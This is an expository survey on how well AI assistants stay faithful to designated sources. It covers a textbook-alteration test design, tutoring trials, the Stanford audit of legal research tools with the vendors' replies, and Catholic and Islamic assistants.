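The owner could start by writing a few hundred questions that the textbook answers and asking the model each one several times without the book, letting it answer from memory. Stored knowledge is most likely to interfere on the questions the model gets right. The owner then makes several copies of the book, each with one kind of change, and asks the questions again with each copy under the assistant's normal instructions.

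| Change to the copy | Question | Answer that follows the copy | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neptune has 15 known moons instead of 14 | How many known moons does Neptune have? | 15 | 14 or 16 |
| The same | How many do the four giant planets have in total? | At least 203 | At least 202 |
| No passage gives the direction of Triton's orbit | Which way does Triton orbit? | The book does not cover this | East to west |
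| A new paragraph describes an invented moon, Nerissa, with an orbit of nine days | How long does Nerissa take to orbit? | Nine days | A refusal or any other answer |

Fifteen is a better choice than 13 because astronomers knew of 13 moons for several years, so a model might have learned that number from older texts. The question about the total checks whether the assistant uses the altered number in a calculation as well as repeating it. Asking about Nerissa tests only reading, since the model can't have learned anything about her in training.

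As a control, the assistant should also answer the same questions with the unaltered book. It helps to put the right passages directly into the input first and turn on the search afterwards, because a failed search could otherwise look like a proper refusal. A program can check the numbers, and a person should judge only whether the altered copy supports the longer answers. The test should also include questions the book never answered, like the one about the Webb moon.

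Even if a test finds no answers drawn from memory, the assistant may still use its memory occasionally. If it does so on a share r of such questions, the chance of seeing no case in n independent questions is (1 − r)ⁿ. With n = 100, this chance falls to 5% when r is about 3%, so 100 questions without a case rule out only rates above about 3%, at 95% confidence. Ruling out a rate of 1% with the same confidence takes about 300 questions.

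## Tutors, legal research tools and religious assistants tied to set texts

An assistant could pass all these tests and still be a poor tutor. A student who doesn't understand the textbook needs more than the same sentences again, so developers must decide how closely a tutor should follow the book.

### A mathematics tutor with three prompts

In *Retrieval-augmented Generation to Improve Math Question-Answering*, Levonian, Li and colleagues (2023) tried three prompts on 51 questions, such as "what is monomial", that students had posted on an online mathematics platform. GPT-3.5 answered each question as a tutor for a 13-year-old in Ghana. One prompt included no textbook material. Another supplied the best-matching section of an OpenStax prealgebra book and let the model use it "only if it is relevant". The strictest required the answer to refer to the section's content.

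Nine educators and designers of educational technology ranked the answers and preferred those from the prompt that made the textbook optional. They ranked answers that had to refer to the book no higher than answers written without it, although they could tell which were closer to the book.

Poor matches between the questions and the book may partly explain this result. The retrieved section was at least partially relevant for only a third of the questions, and a tutor that has to bring in an irrelevant section will sound odd. But Levonian and colleagues found no link between a section's relevance and the raters' preferences, so this explanation is a guess. None of the raters were students, and the strictest prompt never prohibited outside knowledge. The study therefore suggests that people dislike answers that force in material from the book, but it doesn't show what they would think of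 a tutor that could use only the book.

### Trials with students

The largest recent trial found that AI tools designed by instructors for their own courses improved learning (Li, Bray and colleagues, 2026, *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities*). It covered 7,200 students in 55 classes, mostly in applied statistics, data analysis and similar subjects. The researchers randomly chose which classes would get the tools at once and which would wait a term.

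Exam scores rose by 0.32 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.06 to 0.59), enough to move an average student from the 50th percentile to about the 63rd. This result comes from 4,768 students who took supervised exams without AI. Li and colleagues excluded exams on which students could have used AI. They made that decision after the trial had begun, but it seems sensible. They found no clear change in engagement or satisfaction.

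Many of the tools relied on course materials, but the trial did not test strict grounding in them. Instructors built 33 types of tool, including simulations and role-play, and the trial was too small to show which types helped. Li and colleagues did not report how often the tools' answers agreed with the course materials. One instructor changed the prompt several times and still couldn't stop an assistant from answering the discussion questions.

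Of the 1,414 students who described what they valued, 23% mentioned content tailored to their course, and one said this "increased my trust". Almost half mentioned practice and exam preparation. Among the 1,157 who suggested improvements, 20% wanted a closer fit with the course and 23% wanted harder or more varied practice questions. These two wishes can conflict, because new practice questions are not in the course materials.

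Smaller studies are consistent with this. People interviewed by Topsakal, Wang and Small (2026) said the main strength of a course assistant was its close alignment with the course materials, because it kept answers focused. Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025), in *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*, gave 334 university students a textbook, with or without an AI tutor. Students with the tutor scored 0.23 standard deviations higher on a test. Those who had to read on their own before using it did worse than those who could use it throughout. However, this restriction was on when students could use the tutor, not on its sources.

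### What a tutor needs beyond the textbook

A tutor has to know things that textbooks usually leave out, such as the mistakes students tend to make. A student who reads that Triton is in a retrograde orbit may think it spins backwards, and a tutor that doesn't know students often confuse orbiting with spinning will probably just repeat the definition. The tutor also needs plainer words than the book's, comparisons such as a runner going the wrong way round a track, and practice exercises with new numbers.

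Skill in teaching can matter as much as knowing the facts. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM Team at Google and Eedi, 2025) reports a trial of a model trained for teaching, involving 165 pupils at five British secondary schools. Pupils who had the model's support solved 66.2% of new problems on the next topic, compared with 60.7% for pupils who had only human tutors. The human tutors especially liked the model's questions, which made pupils think for themselves. A tutor learns to write such questions from other examples of teaching rather than from a chapter on fractions.

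### The Stanford audit of legal research tools

Lawyers need answers tied much more closely to their sources, and the companies that serve them have promised this. LexisNexis described its answers as grounded in a "closed universe of authoritative content". In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) tested three commercial RAG tools against such promises. They wrote or collected 202 legal questions, registered them in advance, and ran them on the tools between March and May 2024. Legal experts graded the answers by hand.

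They called an answer a *hallucination* if it contained a false statement, or if it was true but cited a source that didn't support it. They called an answer *incomplete* if it was a refusal, or if it was correct but cited no source for its main claims. The table gives percentages of all questions.

| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65 | 18 | About 17 |
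| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42 | 25 | About 33 |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20 | 62 | About 17 |

Ask Practical Law AI had the narrowest set of texts: it searched only articles by its owner's in-house lawyers, while the other two tools searched court decisions and statutes. The narrow collection left it unable to answer many questions, and when it did answer directly, its answers were not significantly more reliable than those of GPT-4 without document search. The same was true of Westlaw's tool.

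The headline rates count false claims and unsupported claims together, though a lawyer would want to keep them apart. The examples below, from Magesh and colleagues, cover all four combinations of true or false and supported or unsupported.

| Answer | Source cited | True? | Does the source support it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The US Constitution protects a right to same-sex marriage | *Obergefell v. Hodges* | Yes | Yes |
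| The same | *Miranda v. Arizona*, a case about police questioning | Yes | No |
| The "undue burden" test applies to abortion laws | A real case that describes the test | No, since 2022 | Yes |
| A bank that receives a loan's collateral has got back part of the loan money | *Robers v. United States* | No | No |

The first two are invented illustrations. The third comes from a trial run of Lexis+ AI before the main test. The fourth comes from Westlaw's tool, whose answer was the opposite of what the Supreme Court had decided.

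In the third example, the tool was faithful to the passage it cited, but the Supreme Court had abandoned the test in *Dobbs* in 2022. A law library contains many statements that later decisions have overturned, and a single passage often doesn't show whether it still counts. To be faithful to the whole library, an assistant has to work out which texts do. Magesh and colleagues therefore treat a citation as unsupported if the source is no longer good law or comes from the wrong jurisdiction. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) similarly argues that support for a legal claim depends on the date, the court and the stage of the proceedings as well as the words.

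Other errors came from simple misreading. Westlaw's tool attributed a defendant's promise to the court, and another answer described the Nebraska Supreme Court as reversing the US Supreme Court, which a state court cannot do on a question of federal law. Reasoning errors contributed to 61% of the Westlaw tool's hallucinations but only 28% of those from Lexis+ AI, where poor searches were the most common cause (47%).

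It is unclear how much of this was leakage, because Magesh and colleagues could see which documents each tool had retrieved but not which parts the model received. They suggest that a model may apply a general rule because its training text mentioned that rule far more often than the exception in the retrieved document. That explanation would fit the experiments on conflicting texts, but they couldn't test it in the audit.

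### The vendors' replies

The first version of the audit left out Westlaw's main research tool. According to Artificial Lawyer's *Stanford GenAI Study Debacle* (2024), Westlaw's owner, Thomson Reuters, objected that the researchers had used Ask Practical Law AI for a purpose it wasn't built for. The Stanford group replied that the company had refused several requests for access to the Westlaw tool. Thomson Reuters then provided access, and the Westlaw tool had the highest hallucination rate of the three.

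Thomson Reuters responded that its own tests, which used questions like those its customers ask and were graded by lawyers, showed about 90% accuracy, though outsiders can't check that figure. The company suspected that the audit included kinds of questions customers rarely ask. This is a fair point, because the audit's questions were deliberately difficult and some contained false assumptions. Magesh and colleagues acknowledge that their rates don't estimate how often the tools get typical questions wrong.

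In *Stanford Study Finds Lexis+ AI Provides Accurate Responses* (2024), LexisNexis defended a narrower promise, that linked citations would be free of hallucinations but not that answers would be perfect. A link guarantees that the document exists, but Magesh and colleagues point out that a tool could keep the same promise by linking to *Brown v. Board of Education* in every answer, whether or not the case was relevant.

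### Later evidence from the law

The products have changed since 2024, so the audit's rates are out of date. *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (Afane, Hariri and colleagues, 2026) tested newer survey tools from the same two companies on 1,647 yes-or-no questions about unemployment insurance in different American states. Westlaw's tool was right 58% of the time and LexisNexis's 64%, compared with 50% for answering yes to every question.

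The two tools failed in opposite ways. Westlaw's found 91% of the laws on the official list, but half of its "yes" answers were wrong. LexisNexis's found only 29%, and 69% of its "yes" answers were right. Some of Westlaw's errors again involved real sources. To show that Alaska could deduct food-stamp debts from unemployment payments, the tool cited provisions on related subjects that grant no such power. (Westlaw's tool accepted only 300 characters per question, so it received less explanation than the others.)

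The official list also contained errors. STARA, a research system that some of the same researchers had helped to build, reported 181 laws that appeared not to exist. A check found that 135 of them were real laws that government lawyers had missed. Counting these as correct raised STARA's accuracy from 83% to 92%. In a smaller check of Westlaw's tool, only 5 of 47 apparent errors turned out to be right, so a corrected list would probably help the commercial tools much less.

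Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025) reports better results for three other legal products, Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage. Lawyers and law librarians graded answers to about 200 questions without knowing who or what had written them. The legal products averaged 80% for accuracy, the same as ChatGPT with web search, and scored 6 points higher for the quality of their sources. All four products had higher overall scores than lawyers working without AI.

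So restricting the sources improved citations but not accuracy. When ChatGPT couldn't find a judgment, its response sometimes stated this but still gave an answer from memory, and received partial credit. A stricter test would count that as leakage. The sample of products is also somewhat selective, because companies could withdraw before publication. Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025) reports that at least one major vendor took part and then kept its results private.

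Users have met the same faults. A public defender interviewed for *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) asked a tool about temporary insanity in Missouri and got a plausible answer citing a real case, but the case did not contain what the tool attributed to it. In April 2026, a federal appeals court found errors in a brief prepared with Westlaw's newer CoCounsel tool, according to beSpacific's *“Hallucinations” by West and Lexis AI?* (2026). Individual cases can't give an error rate. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) cites a public tracker with 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations, 1,264 of them from 2026. But Afane and colleagues noted that most of the matters in an earlier count of around 400 involved general chatbots.

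### Religious assistants

A religious assistant also answers to an authority, but here the authority partly determines what the question means. A true answer is therefore a failure if the authority hasn't approved it. For example, someone who asks a Catholic assistant about divorce usually wants to know what the Church teaches. "Many Catholics disagree with the teaching" may be true and well documented, but it doesn't answer that question, and a reader could mistake it for doctrine.

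Magisterium AI is a Catholic chatbot. According to The Washington Post's *A Catholic AI app promises answers for the faithful. Can it succeed?* (2025), its only sources are 27,000 documents connected to the Church, and its developer, Longbeard, claims up to 100,000 monthly users. Even at 10,000 words each, those documents would total only 270 million words, too few to train a fluent chatbot. The underlying model therefore almost certainly learned about religion from many other sources as well.

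The approved collection also contains texts with different levels of authority. In 2024 it had more than 5,700 official documents and over 2,300 works of theology and philosophy, according to the US bishops' conference in *Catholic chat bot*. An answer based on a theologian's opinion would be faithful to the collection but would not be Church teaching. The assistant therefore has to report a text's authority as well as its content, as with overturned court decisions.

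Kadous, Elsayed and colleagues (2026) describe Ansari, an Islamic assistant that has handled more than 140,000 conversations since June 2023. It searches the Qur'an, collections of hadith (reports of the Prophet's words and deeds), commentaries and an encyclopedia of Islamic law, and it is supposed to answer only from what it finds. Kadous and colleagues worry about invented verses and about answers that subtly depart from Islamic values. Ansari's developers therefore included editorial and theological policy in its instructions, so the retrieved texts alone don't determine its answers.

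*Fanar-Sadiq*, a system in Arabic and English by Abbas, Ouzzani and colleagues (2026), sends different questions to different modules. When a user asks for a verse, the system looks up the exact text and checks the quotation, because even a close paraphrase of scripture is not acceptable. Ordinary software calculates inheritance shares and *zakat*, the obligatory charitable payment, using the rules of the user's school of Islamic law, since the right answer can depend on the school. The Hanafi school, for example, generally requires zakat on gold jewellery that someone wears, while the other three main Sunni schools generally exempt it.

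General models don't treat the schools of Islamic law alike. *IslamicMMLU* (Abdelaal, Al Haffar and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 models on 10,013 multiple-choice questions about the Qur'an, hadith and Islamic law. Average accuracy ranged from 39.8% to 93.8%, and models differed in which school they favoured. A high score therefore doesn't ensure that a model will give the ruling a particular user needs.

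Retrieval seems to help. Bhatia, Mubarak and colleagues (2026), in *From RAG to Agentic RAG for Faithful Islamic Question Answering*, wrote 3,810 questions with short, fixed answers to measure invented answers and refusals directly. Letting models search the Qur'an improved correctness, and letting them search repeatedly improved it most, even for a model with only 4 billion parameters.

### Explaining the texts or adding to them

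In all three fields, users need a model to bring some outside knowledge to the texts, but they don't want it to present that knowledge as part of the texts. The notation from the start can express the difference. Let R be the designated texts, L the knowledge of language and ordinary reasoning that any reader brings, and K everything else the model has learned. For a claim c in an answer:

- the model *explains* if R and L together support c;
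- it *adds* if they don't, whether or not c follows once K is included.

K may still influence how the model explains, since it can help the model choose a comparison, notice a student's mistake or find the right passage. The comparison between Triton and a runner going the wrong way round a track comes from outside the book, but a student who accepts it learns nothing about Triton that the book doesn't contain. "Neptune has 16 moons", however, adds a claim that isn't in the book.

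Questions are especially useful to a tutor because they can draw on outside knowledge without making factual claims. For example, "Does the book describe how Triton spins, or how it travels?" addresses the common mistake of confusing the moon's rotation with its orbit. *On-Premises Multi-Course RAG Tutoring for Business Education* describes a campus tutor with a related rule, under which answers about a course cite only that course's materials, while small talk and requests for clarification carry no course citations. A tutor could also leave its own examples uncited and label them as its own.

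It is harder to tell explaining from adding when the book gives a conclusion without the reasons, as with Neptune's capture of Triton. The physics of the capture helps to explain the page but isn't on it, so a tutor might include it and label it as coming from outside the book. The same difficulty arises in legal tools with the ranking of courts, which a lawyer would call background knowledge, but which can determine which of two conflicting texts is the law.

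Simplifying a text can also add to it without bringing in a new subject. One US federal rule of evidence allows a dying person's statement about the cause of death to be admitted, but only in homicide prosecutions and civil cases. Ask Practical Law AI described homicide as the common use and suggested that the rule could in theory apply to any case. This loose wording extended the rule to other criminal cases, which it excludes.

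Checking each sentence against the sources would catch that error, but it can't detect when training has influenced only which texts the assistant chose. For example, an assistant asked whether gold jewellery is subject to zakat might cite only Hanafi texts because its training favoured that school. Each sentence may be accurate and properly sourced, yet the user could belong to a school with a different rule.
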